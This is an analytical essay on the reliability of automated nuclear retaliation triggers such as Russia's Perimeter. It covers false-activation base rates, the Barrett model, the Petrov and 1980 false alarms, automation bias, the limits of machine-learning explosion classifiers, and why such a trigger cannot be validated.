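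Raising the detection rate above 90 percent would hardly make an activation more likely to be right, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. That likelihood depends mainly on the ratio between the base rate of attacks and the false activation rate, so a tenfold rise in the first has almost the same effect as a tenfold fall in the second. For an activation to be right 99 percent of the time, false activations would have to be rarer than one in 1.1 million armed days, or about one in 3,000 years.

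Designers can reduce only the false activation rate, since the base rate of real attacks depends mostly on the country's enemies and partly on how well the system deters them. If deterrence makes real attacks ten times rarer, any activation is much more likely to be false, and if deterrence were perfect, every activation would be false.

### Where a base rate could come from

No decapitating nuclear attack has happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past attacks. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how engineers count the early steps towards an accident to estimate its risk before one has occurred. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, but its tyres had already failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. Tyre failure and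 a punctured tank were the first two of the four steps that led to the crash that month.

Hellman applies this reasoning to crises and near misses since 1955 and estimates that nuclear deterrence has roughly a 1 percent chance of failing each year, which he offers as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 36,500 a day, lower than the base rate in the example. At this lower rate, with the same sensors, a permanently armed system would be right about 2.4 percent of the time when triggered. Even that figure depends on the assumption that every nuclear war would begin with a decapitating attack on the country that owns the system.

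A triggered system would be more likely to be right if its false activation rate were lower. The invented fault rates used earlier for common causes ranged from one false coincidence in 440 years of continuous arming to one in 10 years. With a base rate of 1 percent a year, a triggered system would be right about 80 percent of the time at the lowest of these rates and 8 percent at the highest. No public evidence shows which figure is closer to the truth for any real system.

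### Arming only in a crisis

According to most accounts, Soviet leaders would have switched on their system only in a crisis. This would prevent false activations in calm periods and keep the system armed only when a real attack was most likely.

The second advantage may be large. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10 percent of the risk of nuclear war over 66 years, although it made up 0.13 percent of the time. If so, the daily risk in that month was about 80 times the average.

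But conventional strikes, overloaded lines, cyberattacks and nervous crews can also make false activations more likely in a crisis. Suppose one crisis of 30 days occurs every 50 years and makes a real attack 80 times as likely as usual. The outcome depends on how much it also raises the false activation rate, which is 1 in 1,000 a day at other times:

| Rise in the false activation rate during the crisis | False activations expected in 50 years, always armed | False activations expected in 50 years, armed only in the crisis | Chance that an activation in the crisis is right |
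|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.03 | 66% |
| 10 times | 19 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 80 times | 21 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 200 times | 24 | 6 | 1% |

The numbers above one are notional, since the first false activation might start a war. Arming only in a crisis always reduces the number of false activations, but it makes each remaining activation more likely to be correct only if the crisis raises the chance of a real attack by a larger factor than the chance of a false activation. The last row is plausible. In an earlier example, war raised the share of time without contact from 0.1 percent to 20 percent, a 200-fold increase. If false explosion signals stayed as common as before, the rate of false activations would rise by about the same factor.

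The base rate in a crisis is just as uncertain. Hellman's figures imply a 7 percent chance of nuclear war in the worst month of 1962, but President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and one in two. Using Kennedy's odds would raise the figure in the second row from 16 percent to between 55 and 68 percent.

But a nuclear war need not begin with an attack on the leadership. Hellman describes two ways the 1962 crisis could have turned nuclear. American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes, and one captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm the weapon before another officer talked him out of it. American planners also considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. In either case, the first nuclear explosions would have been at sea or in Cuba, while the leaders in Moscow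 were still alive and able to give orders. A crisis may therefore raise the risk of nuclear war much more than it raises the risk of decapitation, which is the risk that matters in the calculation.

The safeguard works best in a short political standoff, before any shooting starts. Communications still work normally, the danger of attack is higher, and leaders can switch the system off when the standoff ends. The safeguard is much weaker in a conventional war between nuclear powers, which damages communication lines and may last for years. If the daily risk of false activation is 1 in 1,000, a system armed continuously for three years has a two-in-three chance of at least one false activation. Podvig writes that the war in Ukraine introduced almost every factor that makes accidents more likely, though he sees some evidence that it has also made governments more cautious.

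Arming only in a crisis also leaves the country exposed to a surprise attack, unless its leaders can switch the system on when the warning arrives. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian leaders would have about 11 minutes to decide after both satellites and radars had detected missiles launched from the United States. They assume practically no time for missiles launched from a submarine close to Russia. If Hellman's figure for 1962 is only a little above 10 percent, most of the risk lay outside that month, some of it in other crises and some in periods that leaders would not have recognised as dangerous.

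### A model of mistaken launch on warning

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning that the other had attacked. It is the most detailed public attempt to quantify a related risk, but its model covers launches before any warhead has landed, so it does not describe Perimeter.

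It treats false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is *x* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is:

**1 − e^(−xt)**

A fault tree then connects the alarms to a launch. At an OR gate, the model adds the alarm rates, and at an AND gate, it multiplies an alarm's rate by the probability of each further failure a launch requires.

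The alarm rates come from NORAD. It held a missile display conference when one sensor system indicated an attack, and a threat assessment conference when a second seemed to confirm it. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 999 missile display conferences and six threat assessment conferences. It is not known to have ever held a missile attack conference.

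| Input | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Missile display conferences a year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255 |
| Threat assessment conferences a year | None (four chances in seven) or two (three in seven) |
| Average time to resolve a missile display conference | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
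| Chance that leaders launch on a mistaken top-level warning in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely |
| The same chance in calm times | 0 to 100%, with low values more likely |

In a crisis, the model also counts a single-sensor alarm as serious if officers cannot resolve it before the leaders' time runs out. The chance that an alarm remains unresolved is e^(−w/y), where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed to resolve one. With 11 minutes available and an average of 3.5 minutes needed, about 4 percent of alarms would remain unresolved. If the apparent attack came from a nearby submarine and left no time, all alarms would remain unresolved.

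The computer ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. One version allowed leaders to launch on a false warning at any time, and the other only in a crisis:

| When leaders might launch | Mean chance per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Such wide ranges are appropriate because several inputs are close to guesses. For example, the model allows the chance that leaders would launch in a crisis to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

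History does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out only yearly probabilities above 8 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through those years without a war would still have been 47 percent.

They also acknowledge that the NORAD figures were already 30 years old and that the model assumes Russian equipment and procedures resemble American ones. They say their estimates of how often crises and nuclear terrorism occur are probably too high, but that the model also leaves out many ways in which things could go wrong, which would make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any particular number.

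### What carries over to a retaliation system

An analyst could use the same method to estimate the rate of false activations, by multiplying the rate of each kind of false explosion signal by the chance that the lines are dead and adding the results. In the model, taking both countries' forces off alert for half the time, without either side being able to tell when the other's were off alert, reduced the median risk from 0.9 to 0.5 percent a year. Arming a retaliation system on half as many days would have a similar effect, provided that false activations were as likely on the days removed as on the days kept.

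The model's yearly percentages do not apply to a triggered retaliation system, because the causes of false activation differ. Nearly all the risk in the model comes from ordinary false alarms in satellites, radars and computers. Under a rule that waits for explosions, leaders may arm the system in response to such an alarm, but the alarm cannot meet the explosion condition. Nuclear terrorism contributes very little to the risk in the model. In the crisis-only version, it produces top-level warnings thousands of times less often than ordinary faults do, because a terrorist attack would have to coincide with a crisis by chance. But a terrorist bomb is one of the few events that could cause a complete false activation of a retaliation system. Barrett and colleagues also point out that terrorists might deliberately wait for a crisis, which would make the model's low estimate wrong in the case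 that matters most for such a system.

The model can also inform the base rate of real attacks, because a mistaken American launch against Russia would still be a real attack. If about half of the mistaken launches in the model were American, its mean estimate would imply roughly a 1 percent chance a year of such an attack. That matches Hellman's figure, but his is meant to cover nuclear war from every cause, so the match supports the two estimates less than it appears to.

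### Waiting for explosions

Supporters of the Soviet approach argue that it makes mistaken retaliation less likely than launch on warning does. In late 1983 the United States began deploying accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to Thompson, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar alarm and the first impact. Yarynich said they could respond to an alarm by switching Perimeter on and waiting. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

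Podvig reaches a similar conclusion from the wider Soviet posture. Planners expected enough weapons to survive an attack, so leaders were not under pressure to use them or lose them and could delay an irreversible decision. He considers this posture perhaps the most important reason why false alarms did not become more dangerous. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, similarly argues that an option for the United States to delay its response would make everyone safer.

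Blair, who had helped make Perimeter public, agreed with Yarynich that secrecy about it was dangerous but was less attached to the system. Thompson reports that Blair took Russia's refusal to retire it as a sign of how little both countries had reduced their forces, and that he saw no reason to keep thousands of missiles almost ready to fire.

Waiting for explosions is attractive because it can make a mistaken launch much less likely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one false missile warning a year reaches a country's leaders. If they rely on launch on warning and have a 1 percent chance of believing it, they will launch by mistake about once a century. If they wait for explosions instead, they can arm the system more readily. Suppose they arm it for half of the alarms and switch it off after an hour. If the armed system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of false activation per day, the risk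 in each armed hour is about 1 in 24,000, so a false activation would happen about once in 48,000 years.

That is 480 times safer, but the advantage depends on switching the system off again. Arming it for ten days a year would bring the risk back to once a century. Leaving it armed for a month would carry a 3 percent risk, as much as three years of launch on warning in this example. The calculation also assumes that whatever caused the alarm does not affect the trigger. A solar storm like that of 1967 could blind the radars and cut radio links at the same time, leaving the explosion condition as the only protection.

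The full benefit of waiting also requires leaders to give up launching on warning. Russia's current doctrine allows a launch on warning data alone. If its leaders would use that option in a crisis and also arm a backup system, the country risks both a launch on a false warning and a false activation of the backup system.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The best-known test of this argument came on 25 January 1995, when scientists at the Andøya range in northern Norway launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. The Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice seems not to have reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any that had flown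 from Andøya before. Barrett and colleagues write that it initially looked like a possible Trident missile from a submarine.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to the military leadership during the incident. Many accounts therefore describe the incident as the closest that a leader has come to launching on a false warning. Podvig doubts Yeltsin's claim. He found no knowledgeable, disinterested source who confirmed that anyone had activated the suitcases on 25 January. He also had some evidence, from a message that Blair sent him, that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin a day later. The early news reports were unreliable too. Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. The agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

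If Yeltsin's account is true, the case supports waiting. A country that had to fire before the supposed missile landed would have had to choose within minutes, perhaps before the alarm was resolved. Podvig argues that under the Soviet procedure, Yeltsin and his generals could at most have sent the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did. Even if they had, no explosion would have followed, and they could have stood down.

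If Podvig's doubts are justified, the case is much weaker evidence about leaders, because the alarm may never have required a decision from them. It would still show that officers lower down could dismiss a false warning, as they did on other occasions. In January 1978 a command centre called off the false alarm about Chinese missiles about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 crews were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and the warning system treated it as real. Neither event started the retaliation procedure.

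The dispute also affects the 2013 model, which counts the rocket as the only known case in which a leader considered launching on a false warning and declined. Removing that case would raise the model's average chance of a launch in calm times from one in three to one in two. Evidence that the incident was less dangerous would therefore raise the estimated risk, which is a sign of how little data the model uses.

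In either version, the rocket incident is evidence about only one kind of error, a warning of a missile that does not exist. Waiting for explosions will always help in that case, because there will be none. The incident provides no evidence about an accidental nuclear explosion, a terrorist bomb or a small strike in a conventional war. In those cases the explosion is real, and waiting for it does not help establish who caused it or why.

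### When no leader makes the later decision

The argument for deferring a decision depends on somebody making it later with better information. That is possible while the leaders are alive and in contact with the system, because they can count the explosions, telephone the other side and decide not to retaliate. Once the system loses contact with them, the decision passes to an officer or, in automatic mode, to the machine.

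In automatic mode, every false activation becomes a launch. In the original example, with 9 real and 100 false activations in 100,000 armed days, all 109 would lead to retaliation. The dispute over Russia's upgraded bunker therefore matters for the comparison with launch on warning. Khodorkovsky cites one of Perimeter's developers, who says the upgraded system can proceed without a final human decision once it is in the relevant mode. Podvig sees no sign that the basic principles of command have changed.

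A person in the bunker raises the share of launches that are correct only if he can tell real attacks from false activations. An officer who refused half the time, whatever the cause, would halve both correct and mistaken launches, so the correct share would stay at 8 percent. If he launched after 90 percent of real attacks and 30 percent of false activations, there would be about 8 correct launches and 30 mistaken ones, and the correct share would rise to 21 percent. To do much better, he would need information that the trigger had not already used.

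## Whether an officer or a trained model would catch a false trigger

No public source describes an officer who received launch authority after a false activation and had to decide whether to use it. But people have caught false orders and false warnings at earlier stages, and three of those cases help show what information such an officer would need.

### An alert order that most command centres ignored

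In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces a mistaken order to go on combat alert, an incident Yarynich recounted in his book. The order reached about thirty command centres, from the central command post down to individual missile divisions. According to Podvig, one division's centre obeyed and the rest recognised the mistake.

Yarynich called the order a preliminary command, and Podvig used the same term in September 2026. But Podvig's 2025 paper explains that Yarynich gave the term a different meaning and that the order only raised the level of alert. If so, it did not unlock the launch machinery, and officers who ignored it took a much smaller risk than if they had ignored a launch order.

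Podvig does not explain how the officers recognised the error. They may have noticed that the order skipped a normal step, known that there was no crisis, or telephoned a neighbouring unit. How they did so matters because an officer in a sealed bunker might still notice a skipped step but could not telephone anyone.

One centre in thirty is about 3 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The incident also tested only how officers respond to a false order. A retaliation system also needs them to obey a real one, and nobody knows how many of the thirty centres would have obeyed.

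### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet early-warning satellite centre reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the alarm to "missile attack". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false, and he was right.

According to Podvig, the computer automatically passed Petrov's alarm up the chain, and it apparently reached the General Staff. Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. This contradicts the usual story, in which Petrov saved the world by keeping the alarm to himself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he decided not to report it, and Keating (2026) gives a similar account in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Podvig adds that alarms reached the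 General Staff fairly regularly, and he found no evidence that anyone there was ready to treat this one as real. Even if they had, the most they could have done at that stage was to have the preliminary command sent.

Podvig therefore thinks that other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov. His argument depends partly on a lack of evidence, and he acknowledges that hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents are available. But it fits what is known of the launch procedure, which required explosions before a launch. The military still took the event unusually seriously. A high-level commission investigated and reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

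Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but he still had reasons to doubt the alarm. The visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He knew that the satellite system had produced false alarms before and had entered service only nine months earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) adds that the early-warning radars had not detected any missiles.

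None of this proved that the alarm was false, because the expected size of an attack was a guess about American plans, and an attack on the leadership alone might begin with only a few missiles. But all of this background suggested a false alarm, and the computer had used none of it.

### The chip failure of June 1980

In 1980 NORAD's computers continually sent other American command centres a message that gave the number of incoming missiles. The number was normally zero, and the steady flow of messages confirmed that the circuits were working. Then a chip that cost 47 cents began inserting the digit 2 at random. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs what followed from declassified documents, which disagree about some of the times:

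| Time on 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | A display at Strategic Air Command shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 02:27 | The command orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | The display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
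| 02:37 | A display at the Pentagon shows 200 missiles launched from submarines |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

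At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed that 220 missiles had already landed. According to a Senate report, everyone at the command posts was by then convinced that the data were wrong. Yet the duty officer moved to the higher level of conference, and an aircraft took off two minutes later. The report describes the move as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous.

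The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

The case can support either side of the argument about human judgement. People recognised the error quickly because the satellites and radars showed no attack and NORAD could be reached by telephone. But for half an hour they kept following checklists that apparently had no option for distrusting the display. Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees very little when that person's procedures assume an attack could come at any minute.

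### What the bunker would take away

Most of the information that helped in 1980 and 1983 would be missing or misleading in a reserve command post after the trigger condition had been met:

| What people relied on | Case | The same information in the bunker |
|---|---|---|
| There was no particular reason to expect an attack | 1983 | The leaders armed the system because they feared one |
| The apparent attack was too small | 1983 | Useful only if the console shows the number of explosions |
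| The equipment was new and unreliable | 1983 | Still a reason for doubt, since the system has never faced a real attack |
| Another sensor showed nothing | 1980 and 1983 | If the explosion is real, the other sensors will confirm it |
| Someone with better data was on the telephone | 1980 | The lines are dead |
| No missiles had landed | 1980 | Something may well have exploded |

This is why Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an officer or a circuit triggers the launch. Elsewhere he writes that a launch order from a reserve post would still require somebody to assess the overall situation. Both can be true if the officer is free to assess the situation but has almost no information to go on.

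The value of an officer's judgement can be expressed as a ratio:

**odds after his decision = odds before × (share of real attacks after which he launches / share of false activations after which he launches)**

In the earlier example, with 9 correct activations for every 100 false ones, the odds that an activation was correct were 0.09 before the officer made his decision. An officer who has only the trigger's own readings has a ratio of 1, so he leaves those odds unchanged. He would need a ratio of about 11 for a launch to be as likely right as wrong, and 1,100 for it to be right 99 percent of the time. To reach 1,100 while still launching after 90 percent of real attacks, he would have to launch after no more than about one in 1,200 false activations.

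Waiting might give him some of the information he needs. A large attack would probably bring more explosions, while a terrorist bomb or an accident might not. Suppose further explosions follow within half an hour in 95 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false activations. An officer who launched only after further explosions would have a ratio of 19, and his launches would be right about 63 percent of the time. But a circuit could apply the same test, so an officer is better only if he notices something the designers did not foresee, such as a civilian radio station still broadcasting normally from Moscow.

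### Automation bias

Even an officer with independent information may fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to overlook problems it has not flagged. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, they noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

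If an officer launched after two-thirds of false activations and all real ones, his ratio would be 1.5, and the share of launches that were correct would rise only from 8 to 12 percent. The comparison is rough, because students in a laboratory have little at stake, while an officer about to start a nuclear war has strong reason to check again, though he would have fewer gauges to check.

Training and experience affect the bias. In 2024 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with or without advice from a computer or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A crew that understands how its system fails should therefore do better than one that has only learned to operate it.

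A closer military parallel occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had little independent information about the airspace because most of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. Their conditions were closer to those in the bunker than Petrov's were, and they accepted the system's wrong classification.

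The evidence from recent AI systems is less clear. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report wrongly said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and Keating writes that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. The story depends on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

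Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, but nobody has explained how the analyst used AI or how the error was found. The analyst may have trusted the software too much or simply done poor work. Somebody caught the mistake in time, but an officer cut off from everyone else might not catch a similar one.

Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The officer in the bunker might instead have too little information, because his only source might be a single screen.

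### What a trained model could recognise

A machine-learning classifier could take over part of the officer's task by judging whether the sensor readings came from a nuclear explosion. Engineers give the classifier thousands of recordings labelled as earthquakes, explosions or something else. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches most of the labels, and engineers then test it on recordings not used in training.

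These programs work well on familiar events. In 2019 Lisa Linville and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on five years of seismic recordings from Utah. Both matched analysts' labels for earthquakes and explosions more than 98 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the disagreements were the analysts' mistakes, which put the networks' real accuracy above 99 percent. In 2023 Louisa Barama and colleagues trained a network to separate earthquakes, underground nuclear tests and background noise, and it classified more than 95 percent of the validation signals correctly.

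Even a low error rate produces false signals if the network classifies enough events. Suppose sensors across Russia register 100 large earthquakes a year and a model mistakes 1 percent of them for explosions. That gives one false explosion signal a year, the rate assumed in the earlier calculation of how often independent faults coincide. A simpler rule that reacted to every large shock would produce 100 false signals a year.

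A model could also make in seconds the kinds of comparison that take test-ban analysts several days. Engineers could train it on ground shock, pressure, light and prompt radiation together. Fallout analysis would still take too long, however good the software became.

### Training without an example of the target

Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests, but most were underground, and the last atmospheric test was in 1980. No country has recorded a modern nuclear attack on a capital with the sensors that a retaliation system would use. Schwartz and Horowitz list this lack of data among the main reasons to distrust machine learning for nuclear decisions.

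Simulations can supply some of the missing training data. In 2022 Alex Witsil and colleagues calculated how infrasound from 28,000 simulated explosions would travel through realistic atmospheres, and trained classifiers only on the results. The classifiers distinguished simulated explosions from noise with more than 90 percent accuracy and identified most of the real explosions they were tested on. This is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise an event it has never encountered, provided the simulation gets the physics right.

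The physics of a blast wave is well understood, but it is much harder to simulate how sensors fail during an attack, how many warheads fall and in what order, or which communication lines stay open. Engineers would have to invent these details, and a model trained on them would reproduce the engineers' mistakes. If every simulated explosion in Moscow came from an American missile, the model would have no basis for treating a terrorist bomb differently.

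Accuracy also falls when conditions change. In 2024 Ross Maguire and colleagues trained networks on earthquakes and explosions from several parts of the United States and tested them on regions left out of the training. With varied enough training data, accuracy at individual stations reached about 90 percent or more in the new regions, but networks trained on a single region often did worse elsewhere. In 2025 Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos reported that their detector caught 97 percent of signals from a buried 1.7-ton explosion, but only 37 percent when the waves of a nearby earthquake overlapped them. An attack with many warheads would also produce overlapping signals, though the detector was not built for large explosions close by.

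### Confident and wrong

Many classifiers turn their internal scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

**probability of class i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all classes**

Suppose a model classifies events as earthquakes, mine blasts or nuclear explosions, and it gives a large meteor scores of 2, 1 and 6 for those classes. The softmax formula converts these scores into a probability of about 98 percent for a nuclear explosion. The three probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A designer can add a class for unknown events, but its training examples can include only events that somebody has thought of.

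In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a simple rescaling largely corrects this for inputs like those in the training data. Rescaling does not solve the problem for very different inputs. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network gives almost complete confidence for most inputs far enough from its training data. Engineers have since developed better ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they must choose the test cases without knowing what the first real activation will look like.

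A probability can also mislead because nuclear explosions were more common in the training data than they are in the world. Suppose they made up half the training examples but make up only one in 1,000 of the events that reach the armed system. If the model reports 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1, correcting for the difference multiplies those odds by 1/999. The corrected odds are about 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9 percent. The correction is easy to calculate, but it requires the real base rate, which nobody knows.

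### When declining to answer means not retaliating

Engineers often let a classifier abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. A medical program, for example, can send an unclear scan to a doctor. In automatic mode, nobody would be there to receive the case, so the designer would have to decide in advance what the system does when the model abstains. If it launches, the model provides no protection against a false trigger when it is most uncertain. The safer choice is not to retaliate, but then the system would fail to respond to any real attack on which the model abstains.

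The table applies such a model to the earlier example of 10 real attacks and 100 false activations in 100,000 armed days. The original trigger detects 9 of the attacks, and the model can block an activation but not start one. The last column assumes that real nuclear explosions, such as terrorist bombs, cause 5 of the 100 false activations, and that the model lets these through as often as it lets through real attacks.

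| Confidence required | Real activations passed | Other false activations passed | Attacks missed, out of 10 | Correct launches if all false activations are sensor errors | Correct launches if 5 are real explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 8% | 8% |
| Moderate | 95% | 20% | 1.5 | 30% | 26% |
| High | 80% | 2% | 2.8 | 78% | 55% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.2% | 5.5 | 96% | 63% |

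These pass rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. Better classification of explosions greatly reduces errors caused by earthquakes, meteors and faulty circuits, but it cannot raise the share of correct launches above 64 percent in the last column, because the remaining false activations begin with a real nuclear explosion. To exceed that limit, the model would need evidence about who was responsible and whether the leaders were alive, which the sensors do not supply.

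A model could in principle weigh political context too, as Petrov did. The Soviet Union tried a version of this with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Soviet officials gave the program selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears, and that this bias contributed to the war scare of late 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. Petrov discounted a surprise attack that autumn, and a program given such data would have pushed him toward expecting one. A current model could take in far more information, but it could make the same mistake if its owners chose that information in the same way.

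### Whether AI would prevent more false alarms than it caused

The best case for using AI is in early warning, before anyone arms a retaliation system. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the argument that AI could process more data than people can under pressure, and so reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. More reliable warnings would also give leaders more time and make them less likely to send the preliminary command by mistake. AI would help less against a country with few missiles, whose forces produce less data to sort through.

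The 1980 and 1983 cases partly support this argument. A program that compared the Pentagon's display with the satellites and radars could have flagged the contradiction at once, although a simple consistency check would have done that without machine learning. In 1983 a model trained on many examples of misleading sunlight might have recognised the pattern. But the satellite system had been in full service for only nine months, so its engineers might not have had enough examples to train one.

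Schwartz and Horowitz also explain the case against machine learning. Machine-learning systems are harder to inspect than fixed rules, so they may make errors that a system like Perimeter would not. They work so fast that people may have no time to correct them, and an enemy could hack them. If operators trust such a system more than the one it replaced, they may stop making the checks that caught the older system's errors.

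An AI model's role in the trigger matters as much as its accuracy. A model that can only veto an activation cannot start a war by itself, whereas one that replaces the explosion condition can cause a false activation. The veto is safer for everyone except a government that fears missed activations more than false ones, and such a government is the most likely to build an automated system.

There is little evidence on how much automation changes the risk of a mistaken launch. In 2023 Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 people in Britain about an imagined crisis in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons. Respondents who read that a computer would make the launch decision put the risk of mistaken nuclear use more than 13 percentage points higher than those who read that President Putin would make it. Among 117 members of the British parliament surveyed in 2024, the respective averages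 were 28 and 26 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a state would do before deploying such a system. The surveys measure what people expect rather than how often such systems fail, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the public's view may not match reality.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) advise NATO countries not to build automated launch systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. A month later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI was entering nuclear systems before the safety frameworks needed to manage it were in place.

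The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle together in 2024, though their understanding is informal and not legally binding.

A commitment to human control would rule out Perimeter's automatic mode but could still permit its automated mode, because an officer would take the last step. The commitment would not require that officer to know anything beyond what the machine displayed.

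## Whether the trigger can be validated before it is needed

An officer who can check nothing beyond his display depends on the people who built and tested the equipment behind it. To validate a system, engineers gather evidence that it will do what its users need once it is in service. A retaliation trigger must almost never activate falsely, and it must usually activate after a real decapitation. The argument that nobody can validate a trigger before a war has four premises:

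1. The tolerable rate of false activation is tiny.
2. Observers need a very long time to show that a rate is tiny.
3. No decapitating nuclear attack has ever happened.
4. Conditions in a test differ from conditions in a war.

If all four are true, a government that arms such a system cannot know how it will behave.

### How low the rate must be

If a false activation killed a billion people, a one in 1,000 chance of it happening each year would mean an average of a million deaths a year, roughly as many as road accidents cause worldwide. If the chance were one in a million, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year.

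A government might accept a higher rate of false activation if it believed that the system prevented wars. Suppose automated retaliation deterred enough attacks to lower the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. A false activation rate of 0.1 percent a year would roughly cancel that reduction. The tolerable rate depends on how much deterrence the system adds, which nobody can measure. Even a rate of 0.1 percent a year, which averages one false activation per thousand years, is too low to confirm by watching the system operate.

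### The rule of three

If false activations occur at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is e^(−rn). A clean record makes a rate implausible if such a record would have had less than a 5 percent chance at that rate. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, which statisticians call the rule of three:

**95% upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3 / n**

| Years without a false activation | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
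|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.075 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 |

Perimeter has been in service for just over 40 years. If it has never activated falsely, that record rules out only rates above about 0.075 false activations a year, or one every 13 years. Showing that the rate is below one in a million a year would take three million years without a false activation.

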